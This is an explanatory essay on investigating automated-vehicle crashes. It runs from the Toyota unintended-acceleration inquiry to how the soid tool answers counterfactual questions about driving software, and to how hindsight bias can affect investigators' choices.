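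Electronic throttles made it harder to tell a commanded movement from a fault. In older cars, a cable connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle, which controls engine power. Toyota's Camry switched to an electronic system with the 2002 model. Two sensors in the pedal each send a voltage to the engine computer, which works out how far the driver has pressed the pedal and opens the throttle to match. Software thus turns the driver's decision into a command, usually with no direct record of where the driver's foot was.

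Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. It later paid nearly $33 million in civil penalties after investigations into whether it had reported these defects to the regulator in time, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Members of Congress wanted to know whether electronics or software might also be to blame, and in March 2010 NHTSA brought in NASA engineers to help find out.

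### What the recorders showed

NHTSA inspected 58 vehicles from crashes that allegedly involved unintended acceleration. The Toyota devices for reading the cars' event data recorders were prototypes, and some people disputed their output. So NHTSA tested the devices on a track with independent instruments and compared the recorder data with the physical evidence from each crash.

Six of the inspections produced no usable recorder data. In one of them, the recorder held data from a different, milder impact, and NHTSA believes someone replaced the original recorder during $9,000 of repairs. Another 12 inspections were of cases that turned out not to involve unintended acceleration. In one of these, the driver had lodged a wheel against the kerb while parking and pressed the accelerator harder and harder.

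That left 40 cases. In one, a floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. The recorder showed high speeds, a high and unchanging voltage from the pedal, and a brake-light switch that stayed on throughout. One would expect these readings when a driver brakes hard while something else holds the accelerator down.

NHTSA concluded that the other 39 drivers had most likely pressed the accelerator by mistake. The recorder showed no braking in 29 of these cases, and braking only in the last second or so in six more. In 35 of the 39, the accelerator reading stayed steady or increased. Over half of the cases happened during parking.

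The accelerator readings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the recorder stores an electrical signal, not the position of the driver's foot. NASA found that an electrical fault in the pedal could open the throttle wide only if it mimicked a valid signal. Such a fault would probably look to an investigator like a foot on the accelerator.

The brake readings are more persuasive. A driver whose car surges forward without warning would normally try to brake, and most of these drivers apparently didn't, or did so too late. A malfunction could have affected the recording as well as the throttle, and track tests can't rule this out because they only show that a recorder is accurate when the car's electronics are working. But to explain the results, the same kind of malfunction would have had to prevent braking from being recorded in dozens of crashes, many of them in car parks and driveways.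 Pedal mistakes are a much simpler explanation for most of the 39.

NHTSA chose recent incidents with accessible data, and a crash had to be severe enough to trigger the recorder, so these cases don't show that pedal mistakes cause 39 out of 40 such crashes generally. The agency attributed the rare, prolonged incidents at high speed mostly to floor mats, and did not think pedal mistakes explained them.

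NHTSA also tested whether the brakes could overpower the engine. With the throttle wide open, 15 to 44 pounds of force on the brake pedal was enough to hold the test Camrys still. This counts against many complaints that a car surged forward from rest while the driver was braking.

But those figures depend on vacuum assist, which uses suction from the engine to multiply the driver's effort five or six times. Pumping the brakes with the throttle open uses up the vacuum. Holding the car still then took between 87 and 268 pounds, and NHTSA considered the top of that range more than a driver could reasonably manage. A driver in a speeding car might press hard on the brake, feel little response, and honestly report that the brakes had failed. Of the four values, the command and the motion would disagree, but a mechanic who inspected the brakes afterwards would find nothing broken.

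### Faults that leave no trace

The recorder data were not enough to determine whether an electronic fault had ever opened a throttle. NASA's engineers looked for physical faults in the pedal sensors and errors in the software. Their evidence about the sensors was much stronger than their evidence about the software.

The engine computer constantly compares the voltages from the two pedal sensors. If they don't match as they should, it normally stores a trouble code, turns on a warning light and limits the engine's power. In one failed pedal, NASA found that a tin whisker, a tiny metal filament that can grow from a tin-plated surface, had shorted the two signals together. With this fault, the car could jerk forward when the driver pressed the pedal, but releasing the pedal closed the throttle.

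Newer Camrys used a different type of sensor. In these cars, two separate faults could in theory combine to open the throttle without setting a diagnostic code. David Gilbert, a researcher at Southern Illinois University, had demonstrated one such combination in a laboratory. The faults had to have precise electrical resistances and occur in the right order.

NHTSA argued that if such silent combinations were happening on the road, near misses, where the combination does set a code, should be far more common. If one combination in a hundred were silent, for example, ten silent cases should come with about 990 that set a code. Toyota's warranty claims for the newer Camrys included the code for mismatched pedal signals only 22 times. NHTSA also reviewed 188 alleged incidents in these cars and found neither of the two faults in any of them.

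This is a good argument about pedal sensors, even though warranty claims cover only the faults that owners took to a dealer. But the absence of near misses is much weaker evidence against software faults. A short circuit with slightly the wrong resistance sets a fault code, whereas a programming error or a corrupted memory cell may have no slightly different version that the computer would detect.

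NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) lists three kinds of software analysis: tools that scan source code for errors, a program called SPIN that checks a system's logic, and mathematical models of the algorithms. Using these methods, the engineers found no software defect that could by itself cause unintended acceleration. They also observed that investigators could not recover the software's state from before an incident, either from the car or with a diagnostic tool. Investigators would therefore have found no trace of a software fault that disappeared when the driver switched off the engine.

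NASA was accordingly cautious about whether Toyota's electronic throttle (ETCS-i) had caused unintended acceleration (UA). Emison (2011), a lawyer writing about the findings, quotes its statement that the "absence of proof that the ETCSi caused a UA does not vindicate the system." IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* reports that Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, said there was no electronic cause for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas: "Period." NASA's evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody had found such a cause.

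Safety Research & Strategies (2011) said that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how NHTSA and NASA had reached their conclusions. The firm commissioned Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), which tried to replicate the statistics on complaints and warranty repairs.

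The dispute over software reached a jury in Oklahoma in October 2013. *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (District Court of Oklahoma County, 2013) lists the plaintiffs as Jean Bookout and representatives of the estate of Barbara Schwarz. Toyota had won both injury cases that had reached a verdict since the recalls, according to Claims Journal (2013). Bookout's 2005 Camry had not been recalled, and lawsuits like hers argued that floor mats and sticky pedals could not explain every incident.

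The plaintiffs' software expert, who had examined the Camry's source code, explained that the engine software consisted of 24 tasks, small programs that should all be running all the time. A single flipped bit, a 0 in the computer's memory that becomes a 1 or the reverse, could stop one of them. One of his slides plotted a car's speed climbing past 90 mph after a task stopped.

The jury found Toyota liable, and the parties settled before it could decide on punitive damages. The verdict does not establish that a task died in Bookout's car, because a civil jury decides only what is more likely than not, and the plaintiffs had no recording of the software's state. But the expert did describe a specific way software could open a throttle without leaving a trouble code, which the government's inquiry had not found.

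A factual query could not have detected such a fault by itself, because soid works out what the program does when the computer executes it correctly. Suppose a self-driving car's software sets move = 0, but a flipped bit then causes the motor to receive a command to accelerate. The rerun and the log both give move = 0. Investigators can detect the fault only by comparing that decision with the command the motor received, which they can do only if something other than the failed task recorded the command.

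A flipped bit that changes the stored state would be harder to catch. If the car logs the corrupted value, the rerun will start from it and reproduce the bad decision, so all four values will agree. The investigator would have to check whether the program could have produced the stored value from the previous set of readings.

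## Choosing the critical moment and the altered scenes

A factual query can establish that the software decided to move, but not what that decision depended on. To learn that, the investigator has to change the scene and see whether the decision changes. Before soid can calculate anything, she has to choose which logged instant to treat as the critical moment, t*, and which values logged at that instant to alter.

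### From one scene to a family

Judson and colleagues start from φ, the list of equations for the logged scene. For the intersection crash, it begins like this:

φ: agent1_pos_x = 1.376 and agent1_signal = RIGHT and …

The simplest change replaces one value and keeps the rest. Replacing 1.376 with 1.250 puts the other car somewhere slightly different on the simulated road:

φ′: agent1_pos_x = 1.250 and agent1_signal = RIGHT and …

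The car's decision at 1.250 may tell the investigator little about its decision at 1.2 or 1.3. She can cover all of these positions at once by widening the equation into a range:

φ″: 1.0 ≤ agent1_pos_x ≤ 1.5 and agent1_signal = RIGHT and … and not φ

This is a family of scenarios, one for each position between 1.0 and 1.5 that the computer can represent, with all other inputs as logged. If she also allowed all three of the simulation's signal settings, the family would contain every combination of position and signal.

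The words "not φ" exclude the real scene from the family, because including it would make the answers to some queries trivial. Suppose the investigator asks whether the car might have moved if the signal had been different. The car moved in the real scene, so if the family included that scene, the answer would be yes whatever the software did in the others.

Removing the real scene from the set of altered scenes works well for a signal with three settings but does much less for a position. Removing 1.376 still leaves 1.3761, which the software will almost certainly treat the same way. An investigator who wants to know whether the car might have moved with the other car somewhere else should exclude a wider band around the logged position.

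With the family in place, the investigator picks a decision and chooses between a "would" query and a "might" query. Judson and colleagues give this example:

q = (might, φ″, move = 0)

The answer is yes if the car would have stayed out of the intersection for at least one position in the range. soid then supplies such a scene, perhaps one with the other car at 1.12, which the investigator can use to plan her next question. If the answer is no, the car would have moved at every position in the range. She could get the same information from a "would" query about move = 1, where a yes means the car moves at every position and a no comes with a scene in which it doesn't.

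If a family has only one scene, asking whether the car would have moved gives the same answer as asking whether it might have. An empty family is more dangerous. If the investigator types the range backwards, so that the position must be at least 1.5 and at most 1.0, no scene fits. By soid's definitions, it is then true both that the car would have moved in every scene and that it would have waited in every scene. She can catch the mistake by asking whether the car might have moved and whether it might have waited, because both answers are no when the family is empty.

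### A fixed past and frozen surroundings

Judson and colleagues define a counterfactual as a combination of three things: the real sequence of events, an altered sequence, and the critical moment. They require the past to stay fixed, so the two sequences must be identical until t*:

altered(t) = real(t) for every t < t*

An investigator who changed an earlier event would have to work out everything that followed from it, and would soon be studying a different journey from the actual one. For example, if the other car had been signalling left for five seconds, the self-driving car might have slowed down and reached the intersection later, when the other car was somewhere else.

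The rule does not limit how the scene can change in the step into t*. The other car can jump sideways between one log entry and the next, or instantly stop signalling. Judson and colleagues describe this as letting the investigator "wave a magic wand", because she does not have to explain how the altered scene came about.

The choice of critical moment, t*, can also change what the investigator's question means, because the software may store information about earlier moments. Suppose its stored state records that the other car has been signalling right for two seconds. If the investigator sets the signal to off at t* and changes nothing else, she has described an indicator that has just gone dark. A program that accounts for blinking may treat this as the gap between two flashes and decide to move. To ask about a car that had never signalled, she also has to change the stored state, which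 soid allows.

As in a factual query, the surroundings must stay frozen after t* until the software has recorded its decision. Judson and colleagues care more about what the car "would have decided to try to do" than what it would have ended up doing, because other road users influence the result.

In the real crash, the software had until the collision to reach a decision. When the investigator freezes the surroundings and supplies inputs that never occurred, there is no collision to set a deadline, and the software might go on calculating forever. The investigator therefore has to set a window after t* within which a decision would have been timely. Judson and colleagues propose holding the car responsible if it can't decide within the window. A car travelling at 12 m/s (about 27 mph) covers 12 metres in a second, so an investigator who sets too long a window may count a decision as timely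 when it would have come too late to help.

### Whether a different decision would have helped

Because soid freezes the surroundings, it can't determine whether a different decision would have prevented the crash. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a real accident that illustrates how much this leaves unanswered.

Jiang and Naumov model an accident involving Naumov's uncle. He braked for a yellow light, and a lorry hit him from behind, broke his neck and pushed his car through the intersection. He recovered. In the model, each driver could either brake or continue. If the uncle braked, the lorry hit him whether or not its driver braked too, because it had too much inertia to stop in time. If the uncle continued, there was no collision.

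Suppose driving software had been in charge of the lorry, and that it failed to register the car's brake lights and drove on. An investigator could use soid to ask whether it would have braked if it had registered them. A yes would usefully point to a perception error in the software. But the lorry would have hit the car even if it had braked, so the error didn't cause the collision, although it may have made it worse.

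To establish that, the investigator needs facts about the vehicles and the road. Suppose both vehicles were travelling at 14 m/s with the lorry 8 metres behind, and that the car could brake at 7 m/s² and the lorry at 4 m/s². The car stops in 14 metres, which leaves the lorry 22 metres to stop. The lorry needs 24.5 metres, so it would hit the car even if it started braking at the same instant. An environment model would have to supply the braking rates and the movement of both vehicles. Researchers can get one by running driving software in a simulator, as a later section explains.

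Jiang and Naumov hold someone responsible for an outcome only if he could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. By that test the uncle is responsible for the collision and the lorry driver isn't, although the uncle was trying to obey the law. They acknowledge that responsibility has other meanings. Their test measures control over the outcome, whereas an investigator uses soid to learn what a decision depended on. A court may need to know both, because a car's decision can be reckless or sensible whether or not it causes a crash.

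### A pedestrian reported as a cyclist

Some crashes have more than one critical moment. Judson and colleagues examine two in the preprint's example of a pedestrian who crosses against the signal. At t₁*, the roadside system (the intersection manager) sends a mistaken warning of a cyclist while a truck hides the pedestrian from the car. At t₂*, the car's own sensors correctly identify the pedestrian, but too late to avoid the crash.

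Judson and colleagues ask two questions about each moment, and consider two patterns of answers:

| Moment | Question | Pattern that points to the manager | Pattern that points to the car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t₁* | Did the manager's message lead the car to brake? | Yes | No |
| t₁* | Would a pedestrian warning have led it to brake, or to brake harder? | Yes | No |
| t₂* | Did detecting the pedestrian lead it to brake, or to brake harder? | Yes | Yes |
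| t₂* | If its sensors had also mistaken the pedestrian for a cyclist, would it have decided to brake, perhaps less sharply? | No | No |

In the pattern that points to the manager, the car braked when it was warned of a cyclist, but it would have braked harder if it had been warned of a pedestrian. A cyclist usually crosses faster than a pedestrian, so the car may not need to slow down as much. The car did brake harder once it detected the pedestrian. If it had detected a cyclist instead, it would not have braked further, presumably because it had already slowed down enough. The car's decisions were consistent with the information it had, but the manager had supplied the wrong information, so Judson and colleagues consider the manager significantly culpable.

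In the pattern that points to the car, it didn't brake for the cyclist warning and wouldn't have braked for a correct one either. The manager's mistake had little influence on the car's decisions, so Judson and colleagues consider the car the only culpable party among the automated systems. soid can establish that the car ignored the warning, but not whether it was wrong to do so. A company might have good reasons not to let its cars brake for unconfirmed messages, since anyone able to fake one could stop traffic.

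The question about mistaking the pedestrian for a cyclist is ambiguous in plain English. "No" could mean that the car would not have braked any further, which fits Judson and colleagues' explanation of the first pattern, or that it would have braked just as hard as it did for the pedestrian. An investigator using soid has to settle this in advance by writing the decision as a formula, such as brake > 2 for any deceleration above 2 m/s².

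A factual query can't fully answer whether the manager's message led the car to brake, although Judson and colleagues present the question as a factual one. The query would show that the car received the message and decided to brake, but the car might have done so anyway because of the truck. To find out whether the message made a difference, the investigator also has to ask what the car would have decided at t₁* without it. She would need a similar check to find out whether detecting the pedestrian made the car brake harder at t₂*. The same approach would work for advice from a remote human assistant, as in a Waymo case discussed in a later section.

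Even the pattern that points to the manager doesn't establish that a correct warning would have saved the pedestrian, because the car could have braked harder and still not stopped in time. Suppose it was travelling at 12 m/s, 30 metres from the pedestrian's path, and braked at 1 m/s² for the cyclist warning. If a pedestrian warning had made it brake at 3 m/s², it would have stopped after 24 metres. At 2 m/s², it would still have been travelling at about 4.9 m/s when it reached the pedestrian's path.

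### How these choices can mislead

The answers about t₂* are the same in both patterns. An investigator who looked only at that moment would learn that the car braked when it detected a pedestrian, but not whether it had earlier acted on a bad warning or ignored it. soid's visual interface lets her pick any step of the logged drive with a slider, but it doesn't show which step matters. Judson and colleagues expect her to already have some understanding of when the important decisions occurred.

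The decision that mattered often comes before the last moments before impact. A car travelling at 12 m/s with brakes that deliver 6 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop, so once a pedestrian is closer than that, braking can't prevent the impact. Suppose a car drives too fast past a row of parked vans and a child steps out just in front of it. If the investigator only alters scenes from the last half-second, the software may order full braking in all of them, and its responses will look faultless. To find the bad decision, she has to look several seconds earlier, when the software set the car's speed.

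She can also miss the decision she is looking for by choosing too early a moment, because the software may not yet have registered the vans. The safest approach is to work backwards through the log and question the software at several moments.

The investigator can also choose altered values that don't fit the rest of the scene. Judson and colleagues limit each condition in a query to a single input variable, which makes queries easier to write and analyse, though they note that soid could in principle accept more complicated conditions. Under this limit, she can't require two values to stay consistent with each other. Suppose the software reads the other car's position from a camera and its distance from a radar. If she widens the position to a range and leaves the distance as logged, the two will disagree in most of the scenes in the family. If the intersection manager's message includes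 a speed of 5 m/s and she changes only "cyclist" to "pedestrian", she is asking about someone running at 11 mph.

If the car would have moved in every scene in the family, it would have moved in all the possible ones, so including impossible scenes does no harm as long as the family also contains some possible ones. But an answer that the car might have waited may depend entirely on a scene that could never occur. The investigator should check the example scene that comes with such an answer and, if it is impossible, narrow the family and ask again.

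Nor does soid limit how far an altered scene can stray from the real one. Under the similarity rule that Judson and colleagues considered, the distance between the two scenes, δ, would have to stay below some limit k:

δ(real scene, altered scene) < k

Their own simulation shows why δ is hard to define. It codes the other car's signal as 0, 1 or 2, and the logged value is 2. Changing it to 0 is numerically twice as large a change as changing it to 1, but that difference has no meaning on the road. There is also no obvious way to compare a change of signal with moving the car from 1.376 to 1.250. Any formula would have to make such comparisons, so the investigator would rely on the judgement of whoever designed it.

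If nothing limits the range of altered scenes, its width can determine the answer. Suppose the self-driving car would have waited with the other car anywhere from 1.0 to 1.45, but not beyond. An expert who asks about positions from 1.0 to 1.4 can truthfully report that the car would have waited, while an expert for the other side can extend the range to 1.5 and truthfully report that it might not have. A court would learn more from the point at which the decision changes than from either answer. It would also need to see every query each expert ran, including those whose results didn't help that expert's side.

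### Hindsight

The investigator makes all these choices already knowing that the car crashed, so they can be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) found that knowing the outcome made people rate it as more likely and changed which facts seemed relevant to them. They were largely unaware of the effect.

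The change in what seems relevant is the bigger concern with soid, because an investigator decides which facts matter when she chooses which values to alter. Once she knows the other car went straight, its turn signal stands out. If she had seen only the approach to the intersection, she might have been just as interested in the other car's speed or a cyclist on the far side.

Seeing a crash on screen can make hindsight bias worse. For *The Propensity Effect* (2006), the psychologist Neal Roese and colleagues showed students animations of highway accidents prepared for real court cases. According to the University of Illinois' *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say*, some of the 117 students saw the whole accident, while others saw a version that stopped before the collision. The researchers told students who had seen the collision to disregard it when estimating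 how likely it had been, but the students found this very difficult. Hindsight bias was more than twice as large with animations as with text and diagrams.

The experiment also found that the effect of hindsight reversed when an animation stopped shortly before the collision. People who hadn't seen the ending then rated a collision as more likely than people who had. Hindsight may therefore distort an investigator's view of the early moments most, since almost anyone can see the collision coming when it is close.

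soid's interface also displays the logged scene as a picture of moving cars. Fessel and Roese (2011), in *Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making*, warn that visual reconstructions make events clearer while masking gaps and uncertainty in the data. A car that the sensors lost for half a second could appear on screen as a car in smooth motion.

Professional experience may not protect much against hindsight bias. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which judges who knew the outcome of a criminal case also showed the bias, although earlier evidence about judges was sparse and inconsistent. These experiments measured judgements of likelihood and negligence rather than the choice of counterfactual queries, so applying their results to soid is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

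Marc Green, an expert witness on human factors, thinks hindsight affected the investigation of a crash in which a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety operator was looking away from the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, named the operator as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that investigators are drawn to the last person who could in theory have prevented a crash. He also points out that the software had failed to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian for over four seconds.

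Green infers the NTSB's bias from its conclusion, which is weak evidence, and the board did criticise Uber. But he gives another example of the same habit, the often-quoted NHTSA finding that human error was involved in 94 percent of crashes. According to Green, the figure counts crashes in which the driver had the last chance to avoid the collision, and NHTSA cautions against treating it as a finding about cause. An investigator who always set t* just before impact would be making a similar choice.

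Green objects more generally to counterfactual questions because asking why someone didn't act differently encourages blame. He would rather ask why the action seemed reasonable at the time. His objection applies less to soid than to the NTSB's claim that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash. That claim is about an outcome and depends on assumptions about how a person would have reacted. soid calculates what a program would have decided on different inputs, which can help explain why it decided as it did. Although hindsight can't alter that calculation, it can influence which moments and scenes the investigator chooses.

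Judson and colleagues accept that these choices depend on human judgement. They argue that they can't fully automate the process because they have no computable model of which scenes are relevant or which decisions are correct. They suggest a future version of soid might propose families based on scenes that recur across earlier queries. This could save time, but if the investigator had been focusing too narrowly, the suggestions might lead her to continue doing so.

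A formula wouldn't remove the need for judgement, but research on hindsight is a good reason not to leave that judgement to one person who knows how the journey ended. Roese and Vohs (2012) report that hindsight bias can fix people's attention on a single cause, and that encouraging them to consider other explanations can reduce the bias. Before running any queries, an investigator could list several rival explanations for the crash and write queries to test each one.

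The investigator could also check her choice of t* with people who don't know the outcome. Calvillo and Gomes, in *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*, told one group of participants that only some of the animations contained accidents, and asked them to stop each one when they were certain an accident would occur. The investigator could show a similar group the logged drive among several uneventful ones, and compare the points where they stop it with her own t*.

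## How the program's answer is computed and proved

Once an investigator has chosen a critical moment, a family of scenarios and a decision, the answer must hold for the whole family, which may be far too large to run one scene at a time. If the driving software stores the other car's position as a standard 64-bit floating-point number, there are about 2.25 quadrillion possible positions between 1.0 and 1.5. Testing a million per second would take about 71 years. soid avoids this by grouping all the scenes that send the program down the same path and reasoning about each group as a whole.

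It relies on two existing programs. KLEE-Float performs symbolic execution, which means running a program on unknowns instead of numbers to collect the conditions under which it takes each path. Z3 is an SMT solver, which works out whether a logical formula about numbers and bits can be true and gives an example if it can. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, in *soid*, a 2024 paper on the tool itself, explain that other symbolic execution engines can replace KLEE-Float if they write their results in a standard format. (One sentence in that paper's introduction swaps the roles of KLEE and Z3.)

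### Running a program on unknowns

Suppose the driving software consists of a single rule, which is to move if the other car is signalling right or the gap to it is more than 12 metres:

```
if signal = RIGHT:    move = 1
else if gap > 12:     move = 1
else:                 move = 0
```

In the real scene, the signal was RIGHT and the gap was 10 metres, so the car moved.

Symbolic execution starts with the signal and the gap as unknowns. At each test in the program, the engine asks the solver whether the test could come out true and whether it could come out false. If only one result is possible, the engine follows it. If both are possible, the engine splits the run in two and explores each branch, adding the result of the test to that branch's list of conditions. With no limits on the inputs, the toy program has three paths:

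| Path | Conditions | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | signal = RIGHT | move = 1 |
| B | signal ≠ RIGHT and gap > 12 | move = 1 |
| C | signal ≠ RIGHT and gap ≤ 12 | move = 0 |

A real program has many more paths. Each independent yes-or-no test can double the number, so 10 tests can produce 1,024 paths and 30 tests can produce more than a billion.

The investigator's query limits the number of paths the engine explores. If she changes only the signal, the gap stays at 10 metres and the signal can be LEFT, RIGHT or NONE. The engine starts from these limits, so at the second test it rules out a gap of more than 12 metres and never explores path B. In the simulated intersection crash, a query that varied only the other car's signal produced three paths. When Judson and colleagues let the car's position vary as well, the number rose to 19, and the query took minutes instead of seconds.

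At the end of each path, the engine records the values of the decision variables in the query. soid then joins the paths with "or" to make one formula, Π, which Judson and colleagues call the decision logic. For the query about the signal, it is:

Π: (signal = RIGHT and gap = 10 and move = 1) or (signal ≠ RIGHT and gap = 10 and move = 0)

More generally, if πᵢ stands for the conditions of path i and eᵢ for the decision at its end:

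Π = (π₁ and e₁) or (π₂ and e₂) or …

The formula Π is true of a scene and a decision if the program, given that scene, reaches that decision. soid builds a new Π for each query. Judson and colleagues suggest that a later version might instead compute one large formula for the whole program in advance. That would save repeated work but make each query harder for the solver.

### The query formulas

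In the query, φ now stands for the conditions the investigator sets on the altered scenes, F for the complete real scene, and β for the decision she is asking about. A formula is valid if it is true for all values of its variables, and satisfiable if it is true for at least one set of values.

The answer to a "would" query is yes if this formula is valid:

(φ and not F and Π) → β

In words, if a scene meets the investigator's conditions, is not the real scene, and leads the program to some decision, then that decision is β. The answer to a "might" query is yes if this formula is satisfiable:

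φ and not F and Π and β

Judson and colleagues write the second formula in a longer, logically equivalent form. For a factual query, they use the "would" formula without "not F".

The formula is valid exactly when every run of the program in the family ends in β. The preprint proves this by considering every possible combination of values for the program's variables. Some combinations describe scenes outside the family, and others describe a scene in the family with a decision the program wouldn't reach in it. In both cases the part before the arrow is false, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. The remaining combinations are the ones the program would produce in the family, and for these the formula is true only if the run ends in β.

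A solver searches for examples, so the usual way to check that a formula is valid is to search for an exception. For a "would" query, an exception is anything that satisfies:

φ and not F and Π and not β

If the solver proves there is no exception, the answer is yes. If it finds one, the answer is no, and the exception is a scene the investigator can examine.

The algorithm printed in both the preprint and the version Judson and colleagues published in 2024 appears to contain a slip at this point. It negates the "would" formula and checks whether the negation is valid, when it should check whether the negation is satisfiable. Taken literally, the algorithm would answer no to every "would" query, because the real scene always makes the original formula true, so the negation can never be valid. The theorems state the test correctly, and soid answered yes to some "would" queries in the group's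 experiments, so the slip is probably only in the notation.

### Two questions about the toy program

With only the signal allowed to vary, there are three scenes to consider:

| Signal | Gap | In the family? | Path | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RIGHT | 10 m | No, this is the real scene | A | move = 1 |
| LEFT | 10 m | Yes | C | move = 0 |
| NONE | 10 m | Yes | C | move = 0 |

The investigator first asks, "Would the car always have moved?" The solver searches the family for a scene in which move = 0. It finds one with the signal at LEFT, so the answer is no. She then asks, "Might the car ever not have moved?" The solver runs the same search and again finds such a scene, so the answer is yes.

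If the answer to either question is yes, the answer to the other is no. Judson and colleagues asked their three simulated cars both questions and got consistent answers.

The answers show only that the car would have waited in at least one altered scene. The investigator has to ask "Would the car always have waited?" to learn whether it would have waited in both. The solver finds no scene in the family with move = 1, so the answer is yes. At this gap, the car moved only because the software registered a right-turn signal.

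That last answer depends on excluding the real scene, in which the car moved. An investigator could easily forget to exclude it, because `falsified`, the function that does this in soid's Python interface, is optional.

### Choosing the next question

soid keeps a growing set of proved facts about the program. What it adds after each counterfactual query depends on the answer:

| Query | Answer | Fact added |
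| --- | --- | --- |
| Would the car have decided β? | Yes | It decides β in every scene in the family |
| Would the car have decided β? | No | It does not decide β in one particular scene, which soid supplies |
| Might the car have decided β? | Yes | It decides β in one particular scene, which soid supplies |
| Might the car have decided β? | No | It does not decide β in any scene in the family |

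The investigator uses these facts to choose her next question, and she decides when to stop. Judson and colleagues want investigators to be able to follow up on the program's answers, not just submit a fixed list of questions.

In the toy example, she now knows that without the signal the car would have waited at a gap of 10 metres. To find out whether a larger gap would have changed that, she can set the signal to NONE, let the gap range from 8 to 20 metres, and ask whether the car might have moved. The answer is yes, with an example at 17 metres, so the decision must change somewhere between 10 and 17 metres.

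She asks whether the car would have moved at every gap from 13.5 to 17 metres, and the answer is yes. She then asks whether it would have waited at every gap from 10 to 13.5. The answer is no, because it would have moved at 12.4. She suspects that the limit is 12, so she asks whether the car would have waited at every gap from 8 to 12, and then whether it would have moved at every gap above 12 and up to 20. Both answers are yes. She has now proved, without reading any code, how the software treats every gap from 8 to 20 metres when the other car isn't signalling.

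Judson and colleagues illustrate the process with a short function in the programming language C that limits how a car may accelerate or brake when it is dangerously close to another. Their investigator begins with a factual query. She then asks two counterfactual ones, looking for a scene in which the function both switches on a limit and sets it to a particular value.

The function seems to contain a mistake that such questions could expose. According to its comments, a car following another may still accelerate during a short response time, after which it must brake. But the comparison in the code appears to be the wrong way round, assuming that the variable for "blame time" holds the moment the danger began. Suppose the danger began at time 10, the response time is 1, and it is now time 12. The car should be braking, but the function lets it accelerate because 12 − 1 is more than 10.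 An investigator who asked whether the function might allow acceleration after the response time would get a yes and an example to check. The simulated cars don't use this function, so the mistake doesn't affect the group's results.

The process is inspired by counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an automatic method for proving that a program has a required property. CEGAR starts with a rough model that allows more behaviour than the real program, and refines the model whenever it produces a false alarm. An investigator's knowledge can develop in a similar way. Before her first question, she can't rule out any decision in any scene, and each answer rules some out. Unlike CEGAR, which generates its own counterexamples, soid relies on the investigator to think of the questions.

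### Empty families and missing paths

When a family is empty, the answer to every "would" query is yes. No scene then satisfies both φ and "not F", so the part of the "would" formula before the arrow is never true, and the formula is valid whatever β is.

A range typed backwards can leave no scenes, and so can fixing the signal at RIGHT and the gap at 10 metres. Those values allow only the real scene, which is removed.

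The investigator can check whether a family is empty with one "might" query instead of two, by setting β to "move = 0 or move = 1". Every decision the toy program can make satisfies this condition, so the answer is yes if the solver finds any scene in the family and no if the family is empty.

Π can also lack a path for some scenes in a family, and the same problem then affects only those scenes. This could happen because soid passes the investigator's conditions to the solver, but the symbolic execution engine has to receive them separately. Suppose she gives the solver a signal of NONE and a gap of 10 to 15 metres, but gives the engine a gap of 10 to 12 metres. The engine collects only path C, in which the car waits. If she then asks whether the car would have waited in every scene in the family, the answer is yes. The real program would move the car at 13 metres, but Π has no path for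 that gap, so the solver finds no exception.

The query that detects an empty family doesn't catch this, because the family does contain scenes that Π covers. The investigator needs to search for a scene that no path covers:

φ and not F and not π₁ and not π₂ and …

In this example, the solver would return a gap such as 13 metres. If it finds no such scene, every scene in the family has a path. The published algorithm includes neither check, but both follow from its formulas. Soid could run them automatically before each "would" query. Soid's visual interface should make a mismatch less likely, because it prepares the conditions for the engine and the solver from the same menu choices.

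### What the proof assumes

Judson and colleagues claim that soid's answers are "both accurate and comprehensive". The answers are comprehensive only within the family the investigator chose, and their accuracy depends on several assumptions.

The theorems assume that symbolic execution is correct, meaning that Π matches what the program can do. A bug in the engine could drop a path or add one that doesn't exist. The program may also round numbers slightly differently on the car's computer than in the version the engine analyses, which could change a decision when the gap is almost exactly 12 metres.

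An answer from soid is easier to check when it includes a scene, because anyone with the program can run it on that scene and see whether it makes the decision soid reported. A yes to a "would" query or a no to a "might" query covers the whole family of scenes, so running the program on one scene cannot confirm it. An expert who doubts such an answer could repeat the analysis with a different symbolic execution engine.

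The proof also assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision. Suppose the toy program chose at random whether to move when the gap was between 11 and 12 metres. If the car logged its random numbers, an investigator could treat them as extra inputs, fixed at their logged values for a factual query and left open for a counterfactual one. soid could then show that the car might have moved at 11.5 metres, but not how likely that was. It would give the same answer whether the car moved half the time or once in a million times. Judson and colleagues point to research on symbolic execution for randomised programs as a possible way to extend the tool.

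Programs that run several calculations at once are harder to analyze, because the order in which the calculations finish is effectively another input, which the car would have to log. Ten independent calculations can finish in more than 3.6 million orders, so not specifying the order in a counterfactual query could make the analysis impractical.

soid applies the investigator's window for a timely decision by limiting each path to a maximum number of steps, ℓ_max. Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and together with the step limit this makes every query answerable in principle, though some would take too long in practice.

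The investigator has to know how fast the car's computer was running to convert a window in seconds into program steps. She should separately check that the software would have finished in time. If the software sets a variable called done to 1 when it reaches a decision, she can ask whether done would have been 1 in every scene.

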